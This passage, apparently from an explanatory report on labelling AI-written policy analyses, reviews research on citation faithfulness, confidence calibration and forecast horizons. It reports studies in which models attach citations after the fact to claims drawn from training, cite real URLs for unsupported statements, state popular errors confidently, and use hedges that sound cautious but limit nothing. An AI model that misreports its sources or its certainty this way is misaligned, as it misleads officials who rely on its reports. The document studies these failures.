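Support is also less common for harder questions. In the Google study, it fell from 52.2 percent for questions with the fewest grading criteria to 46.3 percent for those with the most. Agnoli and colleagues compare their result with an earlier audit of AI Overviews on simpler, non-medical questions, which found only 11 percent of claims unsupported. That audit used a general language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, as its judge, so the easier questions and the different judge could both have contributed to the difference. The company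 Oumi, using the same HallOumi classifier, had found support for 67 percent of statements.

None of these audits tested chains of predicted consequences, so an official cannot apply their rates to a congestion-charge analysis. But in that analysis too, a citation beside a statement is weak evidence that the source supports it until someone has compared the two.

### How uncited text enters a report

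An audit of the finished report shows that a citation failed but not where the failure began. In a deep research agent, several language models usually work in sequence. One searches the web and summarises pages, another turns the summaries into notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the notes into a report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (August 2026), Hirsch, Wan and colleagues traced errors back through three open-source systems of this type: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit.

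They compared each component's sentences with the input that component received, not with the original web pages. If the input does not support the sentence, the component has hallucinated. If the input supports it but carries no citation, the error is "uncited input reliance". A component can also drop a citation or keep only some of those it needs. When a faulty sentence in the final report matches its input, the software moves back one component and repeats the comparison until it finds where the error began.

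Planning text is one way uncited material can get into a report. AI-Q's planner writes an outline that has no citations by design, and the orchestrator receives it together with the researchers' notes. For the congestion charge, the outline might contain the entry "Long-term benefits: better attendance raises adult earnings". The orchestrator could turn that entry into a sentence in the report, although it was only a suggestion about what to cover. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator writes its plan before any web search, so the plan can draw only on the user's request and the model's training.

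The AI-Q planner sees search results, but 22 percent of its sampled sentences contained mistakes, not counting missing citations. Hirsch and colleagues do not report separately how often plan text reaches the final report. In their example of uncited input reliance, a researcher's note described, without a source, how a type of neural network can show which market variables it focuses on. The orchestrator put the idea in the report and cited a journal article for it, so a reader would assume the idea came from that article.

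Errors can also begin much earlier, and later steps can attach citations to them. In one run, a search tool summarised articles about a new US Space Force office and added that the office would share its tracking data with civilian users, which none of the articles reported. The researcher component repeated the claim and attached the articles' URLs. The orchestrator accurately summarised the researcher's note and kept the URLs, so the final sentence cited real articles about the right office for an unsupported claim.

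Hirsch and colleagues ran the three systems on 20 questions, with GPT-5 mini as the judge. The cited sources supported 58.7 percent of AI-Q's sentences that needed a citation, 28.5 percent of MS-Agent's and 7.1 percent of TrajectoryKit's. In AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7 percent of the errors in the final reports. The researcher component made errors more than twice as often per sentence, but much of what it wrote never reached the reports. The judge matched human labels on 76 percent of 50 sentences, so these percentages are approximate.

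The most reliable text in AI-Q was extracted from a single page, with mistakes in 3.8 percent of cases, so the researchers gave the orchestrator these passages instead of the written notes. Across 50 questions, the share of supported sentences rose from 64.5 to 69.7 percent. Telling the orchestrator not to use information without citations raised the share almost as much, to 69.6 percent. The standard errors were three to four points, so the size of either gain is uncertain.

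After that instruction, uncited sentences fell from 48 to 13 percent of the orchestrator's errors. The model may have relied more on its sources, or it may have written much the same sentences and added citations that happened to fit. A measure of support would rise in either case.

### Whether the claim depends on the source

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. For example, a model might answer that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cite a document that contains the same sentence. The document supports the answer, but the citation is unfaithful if the model produced the answer from its training alone.

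Some systems write an answer first and then search for sources to attach. Wallat and colleagues regard those citations as unfaithful by design, since a document cannot influence a sentence written before the document was found. Other systems read the documents before writing and generate the citations along with the text, so their citations can be faithful but are not guaranteed to be.

To test whether a claim causally depends on its cited source, a researcher can change the source and run the model again. If the asthma study's figure is changed from 10 to 2 percent, the claim should change too, or the model should cite a different basis for it. A second test adds irrelevant text elsewhere in the input and leaves the evidence unchanged. If the answer stays the same, the model should still cite the same source.

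Wallat and colleagues used the second test on Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained to answer from documents. The model received five passages with each question and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then took a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another document. Adding the phrase to a document about something else gives no reason to think that the emperor penguin is the biggest penguin.

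When the new answer contained the phrase, the researchers checked whether the model cited the altered document for it. The model did so 12 percent of the time for documents chosen at random, 57 percent for relevant documents that the first answer had not cited, and 55 percent for documents that that answer had cited for something else. These results drew attention to the problem, but they came from one model, now old, and lacked a comparison with unaltered documents. The model might well have cited a document it had already cited again, even without the added words.

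#### What the controlled test subtracts

Khan and Bhuyan made the missing comparison in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (September 2026). They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 500 questions from each of four collections. Each question came with five fixed passages, and the model had to end every sentence with exactly one citation.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the passage about Ledger was still available.

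To isolate the effect of the added words, Khan and Bhuyan compared two runs that differed only in whether the words were there:

attributable rate = share citing the passage with the words − share citing it without them

They did this for three placements. The ranges below cover the four collections.

| Where the words went | Cited with the words | Cited without them |
|---|---|---|
| A retrieved passage that the answer had not cited | 2.9–14.8% | 0% |
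| A passage from an unrelated question | 2.2–10.8% | 0–0.9% |
| A passage already cited for another sentence | 78.9–89.6% | 100% |

In the first row, the comparison rate must be zero because removing the words restores the original input, and the researchers had set the model to give the same output for the same input. In the last row, the raw rate of 80 or 90 percent is a misleading measure of post-rationalisation because the model also cited those passages every time without the added words. The researchers had selected passages that it already cited. When they counted only citations for the sentence that supplied the words, the attributable rate was between 10.6 and 19.7 percent.

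This casts doubt on the 55 percent that Wallat and colleagues found for documents already cited for something else. It does not explain why their 57 percent for uncited documents was so much higher than the 2.9 to 14.8 percent here, because the comparison rate for uncited documents is zero. The studies used different models, phrase lengths and scoring rules, any of which could have contributed to the gap.

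The rates for the uncited passages were 14.0 percent on Natural Questions, 14.8 on HAGRID, 9.1 on QAMPARI and 2.9 on RAGTruth. The first three collections use Wikipedia and the last uses other web text. A single rate would therefore describe even this one model poorly.

#### What a moved citation proves

Khan and Bhuyan point out a more innocent explanation for their results, which is that citing the altered passage may have been a clumsy way of following the prompt. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage did contain words from the answer. They did not check a sample by hand to see how often this was the better explanation.

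The test also measures something narrower than causal dependence. A moved citation shows that the model chose the citation partly by matching words, but the claim may not have come from training, since the model could have learned Ledger's role from the right passage and then attached the wrong number. A stable citation doesn't prove faithfulness either, because a model that answered from training and then carefully matched its answer to the best passage would pass every time. The rates are therefore good evidence that citations can be unreliable records of where claims came from, but they don't estimate how many claims came from training.

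### Why rewards for correct answers did not help

Developers increasingly train search agents by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program compares the agent's final answer with a known correct one and rewards a match. This training might also improve how agents use sources, since an agent that reads carefully should answer more questions correctly.

Khan and Bhuyan tested this with three agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, whose developers had all started from the same Qwen model. Any difference from that model should therefore come from the additional training. These are the attributable rates for words added to an uncited passage:

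| Collection | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent improved by more than chance would explain. R-Search was worse on all four collections, but only the difference on RAGTruth, 3.0 percentage points, was statistically significant. That difference was no longer significant when citations were counted more loosely.

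The reward is probably the reason. An agent that finds the right answer gets the same reward whether it cites the right passage or the wrong one, so training does not directly push it to change its citations. R-Search was also rewarded for steps in its search, but none of the rewards depended on whether a citation matched its sentence.

The experiment was designed to detect changes of about seven percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. It also gave every agent the same five passages, although their developers had trained them to run their own searches. The agents might cite differently when they choose their own evidence. Search-R1 declined to answer 52 percent of the QAMPARI questions, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The experiment also had no comparison model trained on the same data by ordinary fine-tuning, so the results cannot isolate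 the effect of reinforcement learning.

Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the test to the reward, so that an agent loses points during training when its citation follows the planted words. But the agent might learn only to ignore stray phrases at the end of a passage, where the researchers always put them. Developers would need a different test, such as changing a fact in the source, to find out whether the claims depended more on the evidence after training.

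### Retrieved, cited and influential documents

A document can affect an answer without being cited, so the system described in *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) keeps separate records of which documents the model received, which it cited, and which influenced the answer.

To estimate influence, the software removes one document at a time and has the model answer again. It then measures how much the wording and the citations have changed, each on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common), and combines the two:

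influence = 0.8 × change in wording + 0.2 × change in citations

If removing a study changes the wording by 0.4 and the citations by 0.5, its influence is 0.32 + 0.10 = 0.42. The system compares each score with a threshold and gives the document one of four labels:

| | Influence at or above the threshold | Influence below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Cited** | Used | Hallucinated citation |
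| **Not cited** | Uncited influential | Low influence |

"Uncited influential" may be the most useful of the four for a consequence analysis. Suppose a newspaper column in the search results leads a model to predict lower rents, but the report cites only academic studies. Checking those studies would not reveal the column's influence, but removing the column and running the model again might.

The evidence for the system is thin, however. Faizan and Alharthi ran it on 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining information from several documents, but they switched off the influence test because it needs about eleven runs per question. The main results therefore don't measure influence. They show that 53.5 percent of answers were correct and that the citations scored 71.6 percent for matching the documents the benchmark lists as necessary.

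The evidence for a gap between cited and influential documents is one worked example, about whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. One cited document had only weak influence, while seven uncited ones changed the output. The model was small, with 3 billion parameters. The system normally labels a document influential if its influence score is above the median for that answer, so about half of the documents will get that label even if all of them have little effect.

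Removing one document at a time can also underestimate influence when sources agree. If two studies both report a 10 percent fall in asthma attacks, the model can still write the same sentence after either one is removed. Both studies would then appear to have low influence, and the system could label both citations hallucinated even if the model had relied on the pair. Removing a document might also change only the phrasing of an answer, which the score would count as influence. A better test for causal claims would remove similar sources together and compare the claims in the two answers, such as the direction and size of the effect.

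The reverse procedure is to keep only the sources the model names and check whether they are enough to reproduce the answer. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance* reports that about half of model-written provenance could not do so. Passing this test would show that the named sources are sufficient, which removing them one by one cannot show. It would not prove that the model had used them, because the model might give the same answer with no documents at all.

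### When support holds but faithfulness fails

If an official opens the asthma study and finds the 10 percent fall, the study is equally good evidence whether the model read it before or after writing the sentence. Asking how the model arrived at the figure may therefore seem pointless. Researchers, too, often write down a result they remember and look up the reference later, and nobody thinks less of the result.

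This argument is strong for a single claim that the reader has checked, but weaker when checking is difficult. Wallat and colleagues give legal and medical questions as examples, because the documents are complex and a reader may need expertise to tell whether they support an answer. In such cases, evidence that the model used the document would give some further reassurance, though a model can use a document and still get its content wrong.

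Faithfulness matters more for an analysis as a whole. A model that starts with a conclusion may cite only the sources that fit, such as the one asthma study in ten that found an effect. Each cited source would support its claim, but the model might reach the same conclusion even if it were given the other nine studies. The consistent ideological lean of some models, described earlier, is a reason to expect this problem in questions of economic policy.

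Post-rationalised citations also make retractions harder to handle. If the asthma study is retracted, the city should be able to remove it, run the analysis again and see which conclusions change. But the model would probably make a post-rationalised claim again with a new citation. The official might then conclude that the claim had independent support, when the model had only repeated what it learned in training.

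In the Google audit, Agnoli and colleagues found practically no relationship between the share of supported statements in each overview and its score for accuracy and completeness on the physicians' criteria, with a correlation of 0.01. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them, at 40.4 and 39.2 percent. One explanation the researchers consider is that Gemini wrote the answers mainly from training and found the citations afterwards, but their study could not test it. A simpler explanation is that 89 percent of the accuracy points the overviews lost were for missing content rather than false statements, and checking citations cannot reveal advice that an answer leaves out.

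For most claims, readers should check support first, since they can do so directly and a claim without support should lose its evidence label. Tests of faithfulness are worth the effort for the few causal links on which a decision depends. A city could change the reported effect in the copy of its main asthma study that it gives the model, add the studies that disagree, and see whether the model's conclusion changes. If it does not, the study may still be good evidence for the claim, but the source field should record the model's training as the probable origin of the conclusion.

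## Confidence and time horizon for claims that go beyond the evidence

An analysis of the congestion charge might include the sentence "Shops in the city centre will close." If no retrieved study supports it and the model shows no derivation, its label is speculation. That word alone does not help an official much. The official also needs to know how probable the closures are, what the estimate rests on and when someone could check it. For a charge that starts in 2027, a fuller label might look like this:

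| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The charge will raise the share of empty shops in the zone by at least 2 percentage points |
| Kind | Speculation |
| Likelihood | 30 percent |
| Confidence | Low; no study found, and the only ground is that some customers now arrive by car |
| Time horizon | By the council's shop survey of June 2029, compared with similar towns that have no charge |

The claim had to become more specific. A few shops close every year in any city, so the original sentence would almost certainly come true even if the charge had no effect. The comparison with other towns is also needed because a recession could empty shops everywhere.

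### Likelihood and confidence

Two estimates of 50 percent, like those of the forecasters with and without polls in the first section, should change by different amounts when new evidence arrives. Suppose one analyst finds twenty cities with similar charges, and shop vacancies rose in ten of them. Another analyst finds no such city. Both put the chance of a rise at 50 percent. If they then learn that vacancies rose in one more city with similar charges, the second analyst should raise the estimate more than the first.

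Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula from probability theory, shows how far each analyst should move. If vacancies rose in s of n cities, the probability of a rise in the next one is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that the cities are comparable and that, before the first observation, every underlying rate was equally probable. The analyst with twenty cities moves from 11/22 to 12/23, or from 50 to 52 percent, while the analyst with none moves from 1/2 to 2/3, or from 50 to 67 percent. One more city would barely change an estimate based on twenty, but an official whose estimate rests on none has good reason to look for evidence before deciding.

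### The intelligence scale and the climate scale

Two organisations have written detailed rules for stating both quantities. ODNI's Directive 203 gives analysts seven bands of probability, each with two alternative terms. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a different scale.

| Directive 203 | Probability | IPCC | Probability |
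|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
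| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

An event with a probability of 60 percent is "likely" in an intelligence report and "about as likely as not" in an IPCC climate report. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so an event at 95 percent is both "likely" and "very likely". Language models are trained on both kinds of report, and a reader cannot know which scale, if either, a model's "likely" follows. The label should therefore always give the probability as a number.

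To assign a confidence level, IPCC authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into one of five levels, from very low to very high. More evidence and more agreement generally mean more confidence, but authors have some room for judgement. Under the guidance, they may not treat the level as a probability.

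IPCC authors normally state a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high. When they know the direction of an effect but not its size, they give a confidence level and explain why they don't expect the opposite. When an effect could be in either direction, they describe the conditions for each. They may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. Under these rules, they would label the claim about shops "limited evidence, low agreement", without a percentage, and mention that quieter streets could also attract customers.

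Under Directive 203, analysts should not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong, which favours giving the number. The IPCC's caution makes sense for a report that governments will quote for years, since readers can mistake a figure with little evidence behind it for a measurement. But a speculation without a number can't be scored later, so nobody would learn whether the model's guesses are any good. For a consequence analysis, a number with its grounds beside it seems the better compromise.

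### How the two quantities get confused

Intelligence analysts have struggled with this distinction for decades. ODNI (2024) released an internal research paper on the problem, with information up to April 2019. In 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages for the probability of a judgement and letters for confidence in the sources, but dropped the experiment. The 2007 version of Directive 203 required confidence levels without defining them, and agencies adopted different criteria. Putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence confused senior readers. The 2015 directive bans that combination, but the confusion continued, and one option in the paper is to replace confidence levels with something else.

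Analysts also appeared to choose "moderate" by default for most reports. A confidence field that almost always has the same entry doesn't help readers decide which claims to doubt.

Part of the difficulty is that likelihood and confidence are separate but not independent. In the paper's example, analysts could plausibly write that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia and that they have moderate confidence in this, but it would make no sense to write "almost certainly" with low confidence. Laplace's rule implies the same, because an analyst who has seen no cities starts at 50 percent and needs many observations to get near 95. Software could catch bad labels by flagging any claim that has an extreme likelihood and low confidence.

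The climate scheme has had similar problems. *Confident, likely, or both?*, an analysis of three special IPCC reports, notes criticism that authors applied the guidance inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remain unclear. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* criticizes one of the panel's summaries for policymakers for using the likelihood terms without numbers, even though readers interpret such terms as widely different probabilities. It adds that "high confidence" at the end of a general statement seems to mean little more than "we think that".

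### Where a model's number comes from

The easiest way to get a likelihood from a language model is to ask for one. Software can also put the same question to the model several times and count how many answers contain the claim. Another option is a verifier, a separate step that examines the claim in isolation, sometimes with a web search.

Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, combined these methods. Their software splits an answer into claims of at most 15 words and gives each one a score:

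confidence = α × frequency + (1 − α) × verification score

The frequency is the share of sampled answers that contain the claim. The verification score is a confidence level that the model outputs on a 14-step scale or, for open models, the average probability it assigned to the words of the claim. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and the researchers tuned it for each model where they could. For example, if α is 0.5, a claim that appears in 6 of 10 answers and has a verification score of 0.8 gets a confidence of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7.

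This number is a likelihood in the label record's terms, although machine learning researchers usually call it confidence. A score of 0.7 doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it, so the software would have to fill in the confidence field some other way, for example from the number and design of the studies it retrieved.

Repeated answers from a model are also easy to overrate as evidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise human authors to write down their individual estimates before a discussion, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident. Ten samples from one model all come from the same training, so they aren't equivalent to ten individual estimates. In He's test on published policy effects, models often repeated the same wrong answer. If nine of ten answers predict that shops will close, that prediction may just be common in articles about traffic charges.

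### Measuring calibration

Nobody can judge a 30 percent forecast from one outcome, because the forecast allows for either result. But across many claims labelled 30 percent, about 30 percent should come true. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies in this way.

A common measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts claims into groups with similar stated probabilities, finds the gap between the average stated probability and the share that came true in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Suppose a model labels ten claims 90 percent, of which seven come true, and ten claims 60 percent, of which five come true:

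error = 10/20 × |0.9 − 0.7| + 10/20 × |0.6 − 0.5| = 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15

A model could get a perfect score of zero here by labelling all twenty claims 60 percent, because twelve of them came true. Its labels would be perfectly calibrated, but identical labels wouldn't help a reader decide which claims to check.

The Brier score also measures how well the stated probabilities separate claims that come true from claims that do not. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim comes true and 0 if it does not. A claim at 90 percent scores 0.01 if it comes true and 0.81 if it does not. The Brier score for the twenty claims above is 0.255, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a model would get by answering 50 percent every time.

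#### Results for single claims

Abbasli and colleagues measured calibration error on TriviaQA, a set of factual trivia questions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions and false premises. The baseline in the table is the probability the model assigned to its answer, except for DeepSeek R1, where it is the model's stated confidence.

| Model | Trivia, baseline | Trivia, claim by claim | Misconceptions, baseline | Misconceptions, claim by claim |
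|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.046 | 0.200 | 0.386 | 0.506 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.044 | 0.123 | 0.241 | 0.376 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.310 | 0.126 | 0.187 | 0.419 |
| GPT-4o | 0.090 | 0.006 | 0.277 | 0.412 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.067 | 0.087 | 0.325 | 0.066 |

The paper's text reports that the claim-by-claim method had a lower error than the baseline for every model on trivia, but its figures show an improvement only for Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o. On misconceptions, only DeepSeek R1 improved. GPT-4o stated popular errors fluently and with high probability, and the method was wrongly confident in them too. A method in which one model cross-examines another for contradictions had an error of 0.112 for GPT-4o on these questions but 0.997 for Mistral, so it does not work for every model.

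False premises are a realistic problem for consequence analysis. An official who asks "How many shops will the charge force out?" has assumed that it will force some out. Scoring each claim separately is still worthwhile, because one score for a whole answer cannot show which sentence to doubt, but these results do not show that it makes the scores more accurate in general.

Developers can also correct a model's confidence figures after it gives them. If claims labelled 90 percent come true 70 percent of the time, a fitted formula can turn future 90s into 70s. In the same experiments, this kind of correction often worked better than the claim-by-claim method. On misconceptions, it cut Mistral's error from 0.241 to 0.057. However, it needs similar claims with known answers, which are plentiful for trivia but don't yet exist for shop vacancies in 2029. A city could start with its short-term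 claims, such as the change in traffic after three months, although a correction that works at three months may not work at three years.

### Whether models act on the confidence they state

A model that acts on its stated confidence should leave out low-confidence claims when the penalty for error is high. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this with exam questions. The prompt told the model that a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost λ points and declining to answer scored zero. If an answer has probability c of being right, its expected score is c − (1 − c)λ, which is positive only if c is greater than λ/(1 + λ). The model should therefore answer only when its confidence is above 50 percent for a penalty of 1, about 91 percent for a penalty of 10 and about 99 percent for a penalty of 100.

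The models kept answering almost everything, whatever the penalty. On HLE, a set of very difficult questions, GPT-5 nano stated an average confidence of 51 percent. With penalties of 10 or more, its decisions matched the rule only 19 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

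Wang and colleagues then applied the rule outside the model, using the confidence it had stated. Every model's score improved, and GPT-5 nano's rose from −0.688 to −0.004 on a scale adjusted for the penalty. They take this as a sign that stated confidence is informative. The HLE results are weak evidence for that, because a program that declined every question would have scored 0, better than any of the ten models even with the rule. Calibration on HLE was also very poor, with errors between 0.47 and 0.85. The finding that models don't act on their stated confidence is better supported, though it comes from 2025 models and penalties that existed only in the prompt. An official who asks a model to leave out claims it is less than 90 percent confident in should have software remove them instead of relying on the model.

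### Hedging words

Models also express doubt in ordinary prose, and a reader might accept "may" or "it is complicated" in place of a stated likelihood. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) compared 75 argumentative essays by human experts, 75 by other human writers and 75 by four language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Bakhshi distinguishes genuine markers of uncertainty, such as "may" or "some studies suggest", from "performed hesitancy", which sounds like doubt but does not limit the claim. "The effect on shops is complex" would be an example, because no survey result could contradict it.

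Performed hesitancy appeared about 0.11 times per sentence in the models' essays, twice the rate of either human group. The models used genuine markers 0.24 times per sentence, less often than experts (0.28) but more often than other writers (0.18). They left the question open at the end of 24 percent of their essays, compared with 3 percent for experts and 8 percent for other writers.

The prompt instructed the models to "engage honestly with uncertainty". Bakhshi thinks this probably reduced the performed hesitancy, but it might just as well have encouraged it, and the human authors had no such instruction. A language model did the annotation, without a full check against human coders. The study also counts wording without testing whether the model had any basis for it, so a "may" counts as genuine even if the model had none. Still, the study gives a reason to distrust hedges in a model's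 prose, because many of them don't limit the claim in a way that a reader could check.

### Onset, duration and expiry

An effect has an onset, when it begins, and a duration. It expires when the outcome returns to what it would have been without the cause. Drivers might respond to the charge in its first week, get used to paying over the next two years and then drive almost as much as before. "The charge reduces traffic by 20 percent" could then be true in 2027 and false in 2030. Shops would respond later, because many tenants must wait for a lease to end. A horizon of "three years" does not specify when the effect begins or how long it lasts. It could mean that the effect should appear at some point during the three years or that it should still be there at the end of them.

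A claim without a date can't be proved wrong, so nobody can score it. The label therefore needs a date or period, a measure, a threshold and a data source, all chosen in advance. *No Note Is an Island*, the study of policy changes on Weibo, met most of these conditions.

The likelihood also has no clear meaning without a date. Suppose a large department store has a 10 percent chance of leaving the centre in any given year. The chance that it leaves within five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, and within ten years it is 65 percent. In an intelligence report, the same belief would be "unlikely" or "likely" depending on the date, which the sentence might not give.

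### How model forecasts fare at longer range

Forecasts, including those made by language models, are generally less accurate for more distant events. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared models with prediction markets, where people bet on events, and measured forecast error (the Brier score) at different times before the outcome was known. Both the models and the markets became more accurate as the outcome approached. Several leading models beat the market when the outcome was far off, but the market reacted faster to breaking news and was more accurate near the end. This long-range advantage is encouraging for consequence analysis, though it may exist partly because traders pay less attention to distant events.

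A model's track record at one horizon is a poor guide to its performance at another, even when both are very short. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) scored models' predictions of economic statistics, made shortly before release, relative to the consensus of professional forecasters. Replacing each model's final prediction with the median of its predictions from the day before release barely changed GPT-5's score but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from −0.029 to −0.132, below that of a simple statistical program.

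*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that adding news articles to the prompt improved forecasts in some subjects and worsened them in others. Models sometimes gave too much weight to rumours or the latest events, or strayed from the question's definitions.

None of this evidence covers time horizons as long as many consequence analyses need. A fair test requires an outcome the model could not have learned in training, so the longest testable horizon is roughly the time since its training data ended, which for a current model is months, or a year or two at most. Researchers could save today's forecasts and score them in 2046, but the results would describe a model that nobody uses any more. Models therefore have no track record at the range needed to forecast the charge's effect on adult earnings, and any likelihood they give for it should carry low confidence.

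### Grading a stated horizon

*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to grade forecasts with a fixed horizon. The benchmark has 500 tasks about AI research, such as choosing which of several research directions will gain momentum. The horizon is three months for 69 tasks and six months for 306, and for the other 125 it depends on the submission dates of particular conferences and journals. The model may consult only papers published before a cutoff date. Graders then compare its answer with targets drawn from later papers, and usually accept some near misses as well as the best answer.

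A report can cite good evidence about the present and still forecast poorly. Agents that searched through the papers supported their decisions better than a simpler retrieval system did, but their forecasts were only slightly better than those of a model given no papers. In one case, an agent's answer scored 0.89 out of 1 for its supporting evidence and 0.20 for agreement with what happened. The agent had ranked a research topic last because the tools for it were immature, whereas the reference answer treated the lack of mature tools as the top priority.

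One of the four common errors was "temporal-horizon drift", in which an answer targets the wrong stage of development. In the congestion charge example, a model would make this error if it were asked about the first six months and predicted new tram lines. Tian and colleagues rated the severity of each kind of drift from 0 to 3. In a sample from one model, answers with more drift agreed less with the later papers, with a correlation of −0.61. Some of that correlation arises because the raters measured drift by comparing answers with the same sort of reference decision that the graders used. The figure also averages all four kinds of error, so it isn't specific to temporal-horizon drift.

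The researchers then added a check between gathering evidence and answering. For forecasts of research directions, this check tested whether the evidence matched the scope and time horizon of the question. With such checks on all types of task, average drift fell by 0.16 points and agreement with the later papers rose by 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain is small, but the check takes little work, and any labelling system could include it.

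### When news arrives

A label can be right on the day someone writes it and wrong by the time the city acts. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, describe a decision with six dates, which apply well to the charge:

| Date | For the congestion charge |
|---|---|
| Evidence written | A study of another city appears |
| Evidence last verified | The software checks that the study still stands |
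| Decision made | The council approves the charge |
| Revision deadline | The last day on which the council can change the plan |
| Action carried out | The charge begins |
| Outcome observed | The council surveys shops and traffic |

If a fact changes at a constant rate λ, the probability that it still holds after a time t is e^(−λt). Rechecking the evidence on the day of the decision removes the risk that the fact changed before that day, but not the risk that it will change afterwards. The researchers call the resulting limit a "freshness ceiling". Suppose national fuel taxes change about once every ten years, so λ is 0.1 a year, and a claim depends on their staying the same until the charge begins in three years. However carefully the model checks the taxes on the day of the decision, the probability that they stay the same until then is at most e^(−0.3), or about 74 percent. Real taxes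 change in bursts, often after elections, so a constant rate is only an approximation.

News that arrives after the decision can reduce the remaining risk if it reaches the right label. Merimi and colleagues had a model write three to eight "watch conditions" for each decision, describing events that would overturn it. For the charge, these might include a rail strike or a change in fuel tax. Watch conditions resemble the signs analysts are asked to name under Directive 203, but software can match them against incoming news. In a test with 128 invented decisions, matching news against the watch conditions delivered 92 percent of the important notices and 20 of the 96 misleading ones. Matching it against all the background information delivered every important notice but also 89 of the misleading ones.

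Models had more trouble working out when a change applied. The researchers gave three models news related to a decision but giving no reason to change it. The table shows how often each model kept its decision, with 16 decisions in each row.

| News | Ministral 8B | Qwen3-235B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption starts after the planned activity | 0% | 31% | 100% |
| Disruption ends before the planned activity | 0% | 0% | 100% |
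| Harmless news | 50% | 69% | 100% |
| Disruption to something the user does not need | 25% | 63% | 100% |

The weaker models reacted to the announcement of a disruption without accounting for its dates. A strong model may have little difficulty with dates, at least in short invented notices that state their times clearly. Real news is less tidy, and the test covered decisions hours or days ahead, such as where to eat dinner, not policies that take years.

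In a consequence analysis, each label would need its own watch conditions and a date for reviewing it even if no news has arrived. If the city's shop survey is late or a rail strike distorts the traffic figures, someone has to revise the label. The old entry should stay on file beside the new one. Directive 203 already requires analysts to explain how a major judgement differs from what they published before. Also, a forecast can't be scored fairly if its author quietly replaces 30 percent with 70 percent after the first shops close.

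## Assumptions, and how labels carry along a causal chain

Stockholm introduced a congestion tax in 2006, so there is real evidence for the first links of the congestion-charge chain. *Congestion Pricing, Air Pollution, and Children's Health* (Simeonova, Currie and colleagues, 2021) found that the tax reduced air pollution by 5 to 15 percent and reduced acute asthma attacks among young children. A model that retrieves this study can easily write that a charge will do the same in another city. That prediction depends on several assumptions, but it can be just as convincing when the model leaves them all out.

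### Where assumptions hide

One assumption in the chain is that children will have fewer attacks because the air is cleaner. The Stockholm researchers measured falls in both pollution and attacks after the same tax, which does not prove that the first caused the second. In the abstract of their March 2018 working paper, Simeonova and colleagues wrote that the fall in pollution was "associated with" the fall in attacks. In the published abstract, they attribute both to the tax and discuss the timing of the health effect "if the mechanism is pollution".

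Pollution is probably the mechanism. Accidents and hospital admissions for non-respiratory conditions showed no corresponding change, which makes a general improvement in health a less likely explanation. Medical research had also linked exhaust pollutants to asthma symptoms, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, *Health Benefits of Congestion Pricing*. But the chain still relies on this assumption, so the label should include it.

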